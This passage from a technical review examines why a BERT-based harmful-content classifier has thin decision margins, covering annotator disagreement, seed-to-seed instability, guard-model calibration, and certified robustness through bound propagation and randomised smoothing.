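which is lowest at s = p. With 60% of the labels saying "harmful", the best score is 0.6, a logit of only 0.41. More training won't raise it unless the backbone learns to tell these texts apart or memorises their labels.

Classifiers are often confident even when annotators disagree about a text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. BERT classified 80% of the unanimous test posts correctly but only 58% of the disputed ones. When it misclassified a post that the annotators had split between hate speech and offensive, its average confidence was still 0.71, whereas a completely undecided classifier would give each label 0.33. Training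 on the proportions of votes instead of the majority label lowered that confidence to 0.65 but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Carelessness does not seem to explain these disputes. The annotators also marked the words that led to their label. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. They had apparently noticed the same things but judged them differently. Still, in 43% of the disputed test posts, the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive, and a two-label toxicity classifier would presumably flag both kinds.

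Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The classifier's confidence had almost no correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04). When it scored a comment around 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called the comment toxic. The confidence of Perspective, another classifier, did fall on comments that divided the raters, perhaps because its training data included these comments and their labels.

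Contested texts therefore lie near the boundary for some classifiers and far from it for others. The annotators of BERT's training data often disagreed, so disputed labels are a plausible cause of its thin margin. They may also explain part of Geometry-Lite's weaker results on its hard subset. One could check this for BERT by having several people rate all 200 evaluation texts. If disputed labels are the cause, the raters should disagree more about the 67 texts that score between the two thresholds than about the other 133.

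### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights of the head and the order of the texts. If retraining with different random choices puts a text on the other side of the boundary, the text's margin is small compared with how much the boundary moves between runs.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on ToxiGen 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 models whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the published version's. They did the same with a second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, and kept 18 of 20 models. For each group, they counted the test texts on which at least two models disagreed and calculated the average rate of disagreement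 between pairs of models.

| Test data | ToxiGen models: any conflict | ToxiGen models: average pair | Jigsaw models: any conflict | Jigsaw models: average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.4% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

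Adding models to the group can raise the share of texts on which any of them disagree, but can't lower it, so the share on which an average pair disagrees is a better guide to what one retraining would change. Gomez and colleagues calculate that a typical conflict has 14% of the models on one side and 86% on the other, or about five against thirty. Their comparison of the models to judges who decide 34% of cases by flipping a coin therefore overstates the problem.

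They also suggest that implicit hate may produce more conflicts, because both groups of models had many conflicts on Social Bias Frames, which contains a lot of it. The other datasets don't support this well. Almost all of ToxiGen is implicit, yet both groups had their fewest conflicts there. Disagreement among annotators predicts conflicts better. The models tended to conflict more on texts that had divided the annotators, but they also conflicted on many texts with unanimous labels, so contested labels can't fully explain the conflicts.

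*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found similar instability on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks, where changing the seed changed individual predictions of fine-tuned models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) kept the models fixed and changed one word of the text, swapping the group that a hateful sentence attacks. The four large language models tested had balanced accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6%, but changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for the worst model and 0.9% for the best. The sentence remains hateful after the swap, so the margin for these templates is a one-word edit.

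Kezins and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, their certificates are exact and their results deterministic. This is true of a trained classifier, but retraining could change its scores and thresholds. If two training runs of their BERT classifier disagreed as often as two of the RoBERTa models did on ToxiGen, they would classify about 14 of the 200 evaluation texts differently. Some of BERT's thin margin could be due to chance in a single training run, and only retraining would show how much.

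### Training on chatbot exchanges and testing on bigotry

The BERT classifier was trained on the varied chatbot exchanges in AEGIS 2.0 but tested on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups. A harmful test text that has only some of the features the head learned to rely on gets a lower logit than a typical harmful training text.

A shift between training and test data can shrink the margin without making the ranking much worse. Suppose harmful and harmless texts have average logits of 3 and −3 in the training data, but 1 and −1 in the test data. If the spread within each class shrinks too, most harmful texts can still score above most harmless ones, and the AUC stays high even though both classes lie much closer to the boundary.

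A shift in data can also shrink the margin relative to the spread, as it did for Sim and Park's fitted boundary on an unseen benchmark. Yadav compared classifiers on 435 Civil Comments texts. Guard models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72, and the best guard model reached 0.83. Detoxify, a specialist toxicity classifier, reached 0.88 in a version trained on Wikipedia comments and 0.97 in a version trained on Civil Comments, but the 0.97 is inflated because that version's training data included the test comments. The guard models scored low partly because the text was unfamiliar and partly because their developers built them to catch clear breaches of a safety policy, while the Civil Comments raters also marked ordinary rudeness.

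The BERT classifier still ranked the ToxiGen texts well. Its best threshold there, 0.48, is close to the neutral 0.5, so the scores as a whole did not move far in one direction. The scores of both classes may still have moved towards the middle. Checking this would require comparing the classifier's logits on ToxiGen with its logits on AEGIS exchanges held back from training, but Kezins and colleagues report no results on AEGIS. All three of their classifiers faced the same change of data, so that change could explain why BERT's estimated coverage is the lowest only in combination with some difference between BERT and the other two, such as a heavier reliance on features that ToxiGen lacks.

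### Light training

Kezins and colleagues trained BERT's backbone for two passes through the data at a learning rate of just 0.000002. Muhumuza and colleagues trained their BERT models for three passes at ten times that rate.

Cross-entropy keeps pushing logits apart even after the classifier gets every training text right. For a text that lies m logits on the correct side of zero, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

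The loss on a text is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, but it never reaches 0. If all the training texts are on the correct side, doubling w and b doubles every m and lowers the loss on every text. Logits therefore tend to keep growing as training continues, unless a penalty on large weights limits them. A classifier with little training usually has small logits and scores near the middle.

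Small logits can still be large relative to their spread. Suppose one classifier's logits for harmful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold at 0, the first mean is five standard deviations above the threshold, and the second is only one. If the logits are normally distributed, the first classifier misses almost no harmful texts, while the second misses 16% of them even though its average logit is ten times as large.

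For the same reason, small logits can't be lowering BERT's coverage. The optimal and pessimistic thresholds both depend only on the order of the scores. If longer training only doubled w and b, every logit and both thresholds would double, and BERT's coverage would still be 55% at one threshold and practically 100% at the other. Longer training would help only if it turned w in a better direction or let the backbone move harmful and harmless texts apart by more than it spread each class out. That may well happen, because the backbone has probably changed little at such a low learning rate.

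GPT-2 was trained with the same learning rates as BERT, but for one pass through the data instead of two. Over the 10,000 harmful texts in the construction set, GPT-2's lowest score was 0.002 (a logit of −6.2) and BERT's was 0.070 (a logit of −2.6), so GPT-2's logits extend further from zero despite the shorter training. One possible reason is that GPT-2's representations are longer vectors, which would make the same change in w change the logit by more, but Kezins and colleagues don't report the lengths. Light training may contribute to BERT's thin margin, but the comparison suggests that it isn't enough by itself to cause it.

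### Random noise in many dimensions

Suppose that every coordinate of a representation changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation s. The logit then changes by the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its weight, and that sum has a standard deviation of s|w|. A text at distance D from the boundary has a logit margin of D|w|, so if the noise is normally distributed, it carries the text across the boundary with probability

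Φ(−D / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At D = 2s the probability is 2.3%, and at D = s/2 it is 31%.

This formula does not depend on n, the number of dimensions, because only the noise along w matters. But the total length of the noise is about s√n, so a small s can still mean a large change. For example, a typical coordinate of a length-1 vector with 896 coordinates is only 0.033, and noise with s = 0.02 is more than half that size.

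In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer updates a language model but keeps the old classifier head, which takes the model's vectors as input. For each of 10,000 Civil Comments texts, half of them toxic, they took the last token's vector from two Qwen models and scaled it to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on these vectors, then altered the test vectors by increasing amounts to imitate an update.

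In the reported results, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing, at a noise magnitude of 0.02. The classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only the mean confidence might therefore miss the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a magnitude of 0.02 as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about one degree. For their main form of noise, these figures are too small by a factor of about thirty. Independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. It is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so it turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They also tried adding one fixed vector to every text's representation and rotating all the representations, and the same magnitude means something different in each case.

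| Alteration at magnitude 0.02 | Length of the change | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each of 896 coordinates | 0.60 | about 31° |
| One fixed vector added to every text | 0.02 | up to about 1.1° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | about 1.8° |

The one-degree figure fits the fixed vector, but the collapse reported for that vector is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every representation changes every logit by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Rescaling the result to length 1 should change them only slightly. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three alterations, at their largest magnitude, lowered the AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52. Either their code differed from their formulas, or another step in the procedure caused the drop.

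The calculation in their appendix does not predict the collapse it is meant to explain. It assumes a typical logit of 1 and a weight vector of length √896, or about 30, which gives the noise in the logit a standard deviation of 0.6. Noise of that size would change the sign of a logit of 1 only about 5% of the time. The calculation leaves out that the classifier first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the training texts, which amplifies the noise. For vectors of length 1 that standard deviation is typically 0.033 or less, so the noise amounts to 0.6 standard deviations or more in a typical coordinate. A steep fall in AUC under independent noise is therefore believable. It would show that a linear head fails when its input changes a lot, which is much less surprising than failure after a one-degree turn. The appendix also says that real updates may change representations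 differently and lists the size of real changes as unknown.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant, makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. The Fisher ratio, one measure of separation, was 4.23 for their base model and 3.12 for their instruction-tuned one. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one has 4 billion, so size could account for the difference. The effect of instruction tuning matters for the Llama classifier of Kezins and colleagues because it started from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, although its name doesn't indicate this. That version has had chat training, so the confusion between harmfulness and refusal could affect this classifier.

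The thinness of the margin depends on how far harmful representations lie from the boundary compared with how much they vary along w. Anyone with the trained classifier could measure both in minutes. High dimensionality is a poor explanation for BERT's thin margin, because Llama separated the evaluation texts far better even though its representations have 4,096 coordinates and BERT's have 768.

### High scores and thin margins

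A high score doesn't guarantee a wide margin, as comment P in the toy example showed, and it doesn't always mean that the classifier is likely to be right either. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, where confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with n_b as the number of predictions in bin b:

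ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. On one prompt benchmark, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

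WildGuard's high ECE on jailbreak prompts probably comes mostly from underconfidence. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 92.8%, and its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Confidence never exceeds 100%, so overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 21.5 points of the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. It caught most of the jailbreaks, but evidently caught many of them only narrowly.

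A single word can also move a guard model's score a long way. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was a single space and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe". This difference of 2.6 logits is larger than the distance between BERT's two thresholds, although the two models' scales are not directly comparable.

Newer guard models still have this weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed guard models each prompt from the XSTest benchmark a tenth at a time. The score often jumped from low to nearly certain when one suspicious fragment, such as "credit card details", appeared. Moving that phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. When a score depends this heavily on one fragment, a single edit can bring even a very high score down to the threshold.

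Lek and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with a model called LLaDA-Guard. It hides some of a text's words and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit, so every word contributes to it. On their held-out benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, and its score rose more gradually over the course of the prompts. About 70% of its training examples came from AEGIS 2.0, so training on that dataset doesn't necessarily produce an overconfident classifier.

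*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a reasoning guardrail with one that outputs only a label. The reasoning guardrail's scores clustered as they did in the one Na studied, with 99.8% at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only guardrail had an ECE of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant.

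Temperature scaling can make scores better calibrated, but like dividing the toy head by ten, it can't widen a margin in representation space or in edits. A classifier can have either good calibration or wide margins without the other.

Kezins and colleagues report no calibration figures, but overconfidence is unlikely to be BERT's main problem. They model its harmful representations with a single bell curve, and 45% of it lies in the band between the two thresholds, with practically nothing below. Because the curve is symmetrical, most of the rest must lie in a similarly narrow band just above the first, so few harmful texts score near 1 under this model.

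## Certifying one text against rewording

If each word in a twenty-word comment has ten possible substitutes, the comment has 11²⁰ versions, about 670 billion billion. That is too many to score every one and find the comment's exact margin in edits. A certified radius is a proved lower bound on that margin. It gives a size of change, such as two swapped words or a distance of 0.6 between vectors, within which the decision stays the same, though the true margin may be larger.

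A linear head needs no bound because its exact margin in representation space can be computed with one division. The backbone is harder to certify because a changed word's effect on the representation depends on every layer. Bound propagation follows a whole set of rewordings through the network and computes bounds that enclose all the results. Randomised smoothing derives a certified radius from how the network classifies thousands of noisy copies of the text, without analysing its layers.

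### Pushing a box through the network

Bound propagation usually starts from the vectors that a model looks up for each token, before its layers mix them. It draws a box around each word's vector, large enough to hold the vectors of the word's near-synonyms. A box is a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. Together, the boxes contain every combination of substitutes, so one calculation can cover all 670 billion billion versions.

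Each layer then turns the ranges it receives into new ranges. If coordinate i lies within r_i of a central value c_i, the result of a linear formula lies between

w·c + b − Σ|w_i| r_i  and  w·c + b + Σ|w_i| r_i

The toy head from earlier has w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a threshold of 0 in logits. Comment P has the representation (2, 1) and a logit of 5. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.5 from P, the logit stays between 1.5 and 8.5, so the head flags every point in that box. If each can move by up to 0.8, the logit can fall to −0.6, and the proof fails. The certified radius is 5/7, or about 0.71 per coordinate. The single-word swap that moved P to (0.8, 0.1) changed the first coordinate by 1.2, which puts it outside the certified box, so it doesn't contradict the certificate.

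In a deeper network, the output ranges of one layer become the input box of the next. Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, and applying this rule to both ends of a unit's input range gives its output range. If the lower end of the final logit's range is above the threshold, the classifier flags every version of the text.

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied bound propagation to toxicity detection. They first trained their own word vectors, because ordinary ones may place two equivalent insults far apart. For two words at distance d, the training loss was αd if they were similar, which pulls them together, and max(0, m − d) if they were dissimilar, which pushes them at least m apart. They then froze these vectors and trained a small transformer on top to separate neutral comments from offensive and hateful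 ones.

For each test sentence, they searched for the largest ε at which the proof still worked when every word's vector could change by up to ε in each coordinate. They compared ε with δ, the largest difference in any coordinate between common toxic words and their 50 nearest neighbours. If δ is no larger than ε, no combination of these replacements can change the verdict. The classifier had three transformer blocks and was 95% accurate. Of the 50 test sentences, 25 were certified, but with so few sentences, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

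The 50 nearest neighbours of a toxic word aren't all equivalent to it. Chen and colleagues list pairs that match insults with fragments of words, and one that matches "gay" with "bi", neither of which is toxic in itself. The proof therefore has to cover replacements that change the meaning, which makes it harder than necessary. It also covers only replacements of one token by another single token. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate would protect against deliberately misspelled swearwords, but it applies only if the misspelling is a single token whose vector lies inside the box. Tokenizers usually split unfamiliar spellings into several tokens.

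### Why bounds loosen with depth

A box gives the range of each coordinate separately, so it can include combinations of values that can't occur. Suppose two coordinates each range from −1 to 1, so that the possible inputs form a square, and a layer rotates the square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, and its corners contain points that no input can reach. If the next layer also rotates by 45 degrees, the calculation starts from this larger box and widens it by the same factor. After eight such layers the square is back where it began, but the calculated box is 16 times as wide.

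Real layers do more than rotate, but the excess accumulates in the same way. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple interval bounds typically can't certify anything useful in networks with more than ten layers.

Chen and colleagues used a better shape, the zonotope. It consists of all the points

c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ_p g_p

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each λ can take any value from −1 to 1. Because several coordinates can depend on the same λ, a zonotope records which of them move together. Rotating it just rotates c and the g's, so the ten layers in the example would add no excess at all. But a transformer also multiplies uncertain quantities by each other and applies curved functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The result of such a step is generally not a zonotope, so the method has to enclose it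 in a slightly larger one, and this excess also builds up from block to block.

In a second experiment in the same study, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to predict from census records, written as sentences, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tried to prove that swapping gender words could not change the prediction. Models with eight and ten blocks were both 88% accurate, but the proof succeeded for 90% of sentences with eight blocks and only 12% with ten. The added depth may have made the bounds too loose, or the larger model may react to gender words. The method can't distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues left BERT out of their tests because verifying it would have been intractable.

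They call their method "sound but incomplete", meaning that every certificate it issues is correct, but it may fail to certify a text even when no permitted rewording would change the text's classification.

Casadio and colleagues' results show how often a verification program can fail to prove that a safe box is safe. They tried four programs on one small network, using the same boxes around medical questions. CORA proved 29% of the boxes safe, ERAN 57%, Marabou 82% and αβ-CROWN 88%. All four produce valid proofs, so at least 88% of the boxes were safe, and at least 59% of all the boxes were safe ones that CORA failed to prove. Marabou and αβ-CROWN get tighter results by splitting the problem at individual ReLU units into separate cases for positive and negative inputs. The number of cases can double with every split, which limits the approach to fairly small networks.

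Chen and colleagues' test may also have produced fewer certificates because it uses a uniform ε. Every word in the sentence gets the ε that the word with the most distant neighbours needs, so the proof has to cover many points that correspond to no permitted replacement.

### The embedding gap

Even with perfectly tight bounds, a proof about a box of vectors is useful only if the box contains texts. Every point near an image's vector is a slightly different image, but sentences are discrete, so nearly all the points near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for the opposite problem, where a region contains sentences that don't belong there.

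In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) introduced a software tool for studying the problem. They noted that BERT has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier of the time could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. They therefore verified only a small classifier that takes the transformer's sentence vectors as input. Kezins and colleagues later divided their classifiers in the same way, and Luca Arnaboldi worked on both projects. With this division, a proof doesn't cover the step that turns text into a vector.

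The 2024 study measured how many sentences such proofs cover. It used two datasets, one of questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, mixed with other questions, and one of medical and non-medical queries. The researchers computed a vector for each sentence and reduced it to 30 coordinates. They trained a small network to recognise the positive class (questions about being a machine, or medical queries) and drew a cube around every positive training sentence, which gave 3,400 cubes for the first dataset and 989 for the second.

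They then generated 144,500 rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones by adding typos and by deleting, repeating or reordering words. For the medical questions, they also used paraphrases from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. They counted how many rewordings fell inside any of the cubes.

| Shape around each sentence | Robot: shapes proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: shapes proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
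|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.005 each way | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 each way | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

(The proofs in the first row come from ERAN and the others from Marabou.)

The small cubes are easy to prove, but only ten of the 11,209 reworded medical questions fell inside any of the 989 cubes. Although special training raised the share of proved cubes to 99.6%, no more of the questions fell inside them. Reporting only this percentage would make the classifier look almost fully certified, when the proofs covered hardly any new sentences.

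Cubes ten times as wide contain many more sentences, but their volume is 10³⁰ times as large because there are 30 coordinates. Most of the added volume contains no sentences, yet the proof fails if even one point in it is on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Boxes built from paraphrases

The third row of the table comes from boxes fitted to the sentences themselves. For the robot questions, Casadio and colleagues computed vectors for each sentence and six word-level variants, then drew a box spanning the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. They rotated the axes beforehand so that the boxes would fit the cloud of sentences more closely. The convex hull of the seven points, the tightest convex shape around them, would contain less empty space, but its computing time grows roughly as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions, which here is 7¹⁵, or almost five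 trillion.

For the robot questions, these boxes have nearly the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more rewordings and are more than six times as likely to pass the proof, so a region's shape matters as well as its size. Together, the boxes fill less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the space spanned by the training sentences but contain almost half of the reworded questions, which shows how unevenly sentences are spread.

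The figure of 47.7% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the rewordings included the same kinds of edits that had shaped the boxes, and because the count included rewordings inside all the boxes, not only the proved ones. A single huge box around all the positive robot questions contained 50.9% of the rewordings, but ERAN could prove nothing about it. The difficulty of drawing one shape around many texts also arises with Kezins and colleagues' harmful regions.

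Casadio and colleagues next trained the classifier to handle the boxes. At each step, their algorithm searched each box for the point the classifier handled worst and trained on that point as well. Marabou could then verify 45.1% of the robot boxes, up from 11.7%, and 82.2% of the medical boxes, up from 61.6%. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by only about one percentage point in both cases.

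Adding the rewordings to the training data as normal examples did not help. The robot figure stayed at 11.3% and the medical one fell to 38.2%. A likely reason is that an added example affects the classifier mainly around one point, while a proof depends on the worst point in the box, which may be a corner far from any sentence.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information about meaning in the paraphrases. Their comparison supports this for the medical questions but only weakly for the robot questions. Training without paraphrases, against plain cubes reaching 0.05 in each direction, raised the share of proved robot boxes to 41.9%, which is 30 of the 33 points gained. It raised the share for the medical questions to only 66.2%, which is 5 of the 21 points gained.

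If the proved boxes contain a proportional share of the rewordings, the proofs for the trained classifiers cover about a fifth to a quarter of them. The estimate is rough because large boxes hold more sentences and are harder to prove, but this share is still far larger than the small cubes can cover.

### What the training costs

In a further experiment, Casadio and colleagues built the boxes from a wider mix of rewordings, including paraphrases by the chatbot Vicuna. Training against these boxes raised recall on reworded robot questions from 72% to 95%. On the original test questions, recall rose from 91% to 99%, but precision fell from 96% to 85%.

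The loss was much larger with vectors from a GPT-based model of 2.7 billion parameters. Recall on the original questions rose from 87% to 99.8%, but precision fell from 97% to 60%. If positive and negative questions are equally common in the test set, as they are in the dataset, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 66%. The classifier had moved its boundary away from the positive questions by flagging most of the negative ones too. The BERT classifier of Kezins and colleagues also gains recall and loses precision at its pessimistic threshold.

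Some boxes also contain sentences that don't deserve the box's label. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase a question that ended by asking whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This no longer asks about being human, but a box built around it requires the classifier to label it as if it did. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot dataset. They judged that 78% and 70% of them still deserved the original label, but often disagreed about which ones.

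A paraphrasing model could easily turn an insult into polite criticism in the same way. The proof for the resulting box would be correct, but it would guarantee that the classifier flags a harmless comment. As Casadio and colleagues point out, these mistakes cause false alarms rather than missed harm, as long as every certified box belongs to the class the filter is meant to catch.

### Voting over noisy copies

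Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth by changing the classifier. It runs the original classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and flags the input if the classifier flags more than a share τ of the copies. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not the original one. In the simplest version, the input is a vector, and the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation s.

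Suppose the original classifier flags a share p of the copies, and someone then moves the input by a distance d. The share it flags after the move depends on which copies it flags. That share is lowest if the flagged copies are those that the move makes rarest, which lie furthest in the direction opposite to the move. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other set of copies with share p gives a lower share after the move.

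Let u be a copy's position along the direction of the move, measured from the original input. Before the move, u is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s. In the worst case the classifier flags exactly the copies with

u ≤ s·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. After the move, u is distributed around d instead of 0, and the share of copies below the same cut-off is

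Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s)

The input stays flagged as long as this share is greater than τ. Solving for d gives the certified radius:

R = s(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the second term is zero. An input with p = 0.90 has a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and one with p = 0.55 has a radius of 0.5 × 0.126 = 0.06. The certified radius is therefore very small for an input near the boundary. A linear classifier can have a margin this small, so the small radius isn't a weakness of the proof. If a point lies at distance D from a linear boundary, the classifier flags a share Φ(D/s) of its noisy copies. Putting this share into the formula with τ = 0.5 gives R = D, the exact margin.

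In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the usual procedure is to classify several thousand copies and use a lower confidence limit for p from an exact binomial interval. This caps the radius. Even if the classifier flags all of 10,000 copies, the 99% lower limit is 0.9995, and with s = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.66. If it flags 55 of 100 copies, the lower limit is below 0.5 and there is no certificate. The certificate also holds only with 99% confidence, whereas a proof from bound propagation doesn't carry the remaining 1% risk.

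More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it usually lowers p because the copies become harder to recognise. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment with noise on text vectors shows how quickly that can happen with a classifier that has never seen noisy inputs.

### Deleting and replacing words

Adding noise to a text's embedding vectors gives a radius measured in embedding space, so the embedding gap applies here too. Smoothing methods made for text instead add noise to the words, by randomly deleting them, masking them, or replacing them with synonyms or random tokens. The certified radius is then a number of changed words.

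Deletion allows a simple proof. Suppose the method deletes each word independently with probability β, and a writer replaces k words. With probability βᵏ, the noise deletes all k of the replaced words, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. The replacement can affect only the other copies, which make up a share 1 − βᵏ. If the classifier flags a share p of the original's copies, it must still flag at least

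p − (1 − βᵏ)

of the copies after the change. The text keeps its certificate as long as this is greater than τ. The table compares the result for β = 0.9 with the radius under normally distributed noise, taking p as known and τ as 0.5.

| Share of copies flagged | Radius in vectors, s = 0.5 | Replaced words covered, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 2 |
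| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |

A certificate for six words requires the classifier to recognise harm from very little text. With a deletion rate of 90%, a twenty-word comment shrinks to two words on average. A long post can lose far more words and stay recognisable, so a single rate is a poor fit for texts of different lengths. AdaptDel, a recent method, varies the deletion rate with the text and certifies against a certain number of inserted, removed or replaced words. Its proof must be more general than the one above, because an edit that changes the text's length can also change the deletion rate.

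CluCERT, another recent method, makes noisy copies by substituting synonyms. Before the vote, it groups the copies by meaning to filter out those that no longer mean the same as the original. This can raise p, and with it the certified radius, because fewer of the remaining copies have lost their harmful content.

Smoothing's main advantage is that it works on large models. In Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the methods based on bound propagation handled networks of about 100,000 parameters, or a million for some transformers. The smoothing methods mostly handled transformers with 100 million to a billion parameters, a range that includes BERT. Where the survey gives a number, these methods needed between 5,000 and about 30,000 noisy copies of each text.

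### A joint certificate for text and images

Some text and images are harmful only together, as when a harmless caption turns a harmless photograph into a racist joke. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a certificate for this case. It covers all changes that both append up to d tokens to the text and move the image by up to a distance ε.

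Separate certificates for the image and the text are not enough, because each assumes that the other input stays the same. A small change to both could still reverse the verdict. The joint proof again uses the worst classifier with a given p. It depends on the ratio of each noisy copy's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. Because the noise in the text is independent of the noise in the image, this ratio is the product of a ratio for the text and a ratio for the image. The worst classifier flags the copies whose ratio is below some cut-off t.

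With text alone, many copies have the same ratio, so there may be no t that gives a flagged share of exactly p. The continuous noise in the image breaks these ties, so the share below t rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a simple numerical search finds the one value of t that gives p. The calculation then finds the share of copies that remain below t after the change and compares it with τ.

Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text. They used 400 examples, derived from a collection of hateful memes, whose image and text LLaVA-Guard judged safe separately but unsafe together. They added normally distributed noise to the image and, with probability β = 0.25, replaced each appended token with a random one. The results below are averages over the 100 examples on which the text-only or the joint method gave a useful certificate.

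| Method | Certified image radius | Certified appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

The joint certificate is only slightly weaker than the separate ones, but the figures depend heavily on the threshold τ, which Delattre and colleagues set at 0.000046. With β = 0.25, the noise replaces a given appended token in only a quarter of the copies, so a majority threshold of 0.5 would be practically impossible to certify, even against one token. At τ = 0.000046, the filter flags an example if more than about one in 21,700 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. Four flagged copies out of 10,000 are enough to establish with 99% confidence that the rate exceeds τ.

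The same choice adds 3.91s to every image radius compared with τ = 0.5. The averages were probably computed with s = 1, because another of their results with that setting gives the same 3.07 tokens. In that case, LLaVA-Guard flags only about 53% of the noisy copies of an example with an image radius of 3.99. With τ = 0.5, that radius would be 0.08. Lowering τ widens the certified margin around harmful content, just as lowering a classifier's threshold does, and carries the same risk of false alarms. A harmless meme passes only if LLaVA-Guard flags almost none of its noisy copies.

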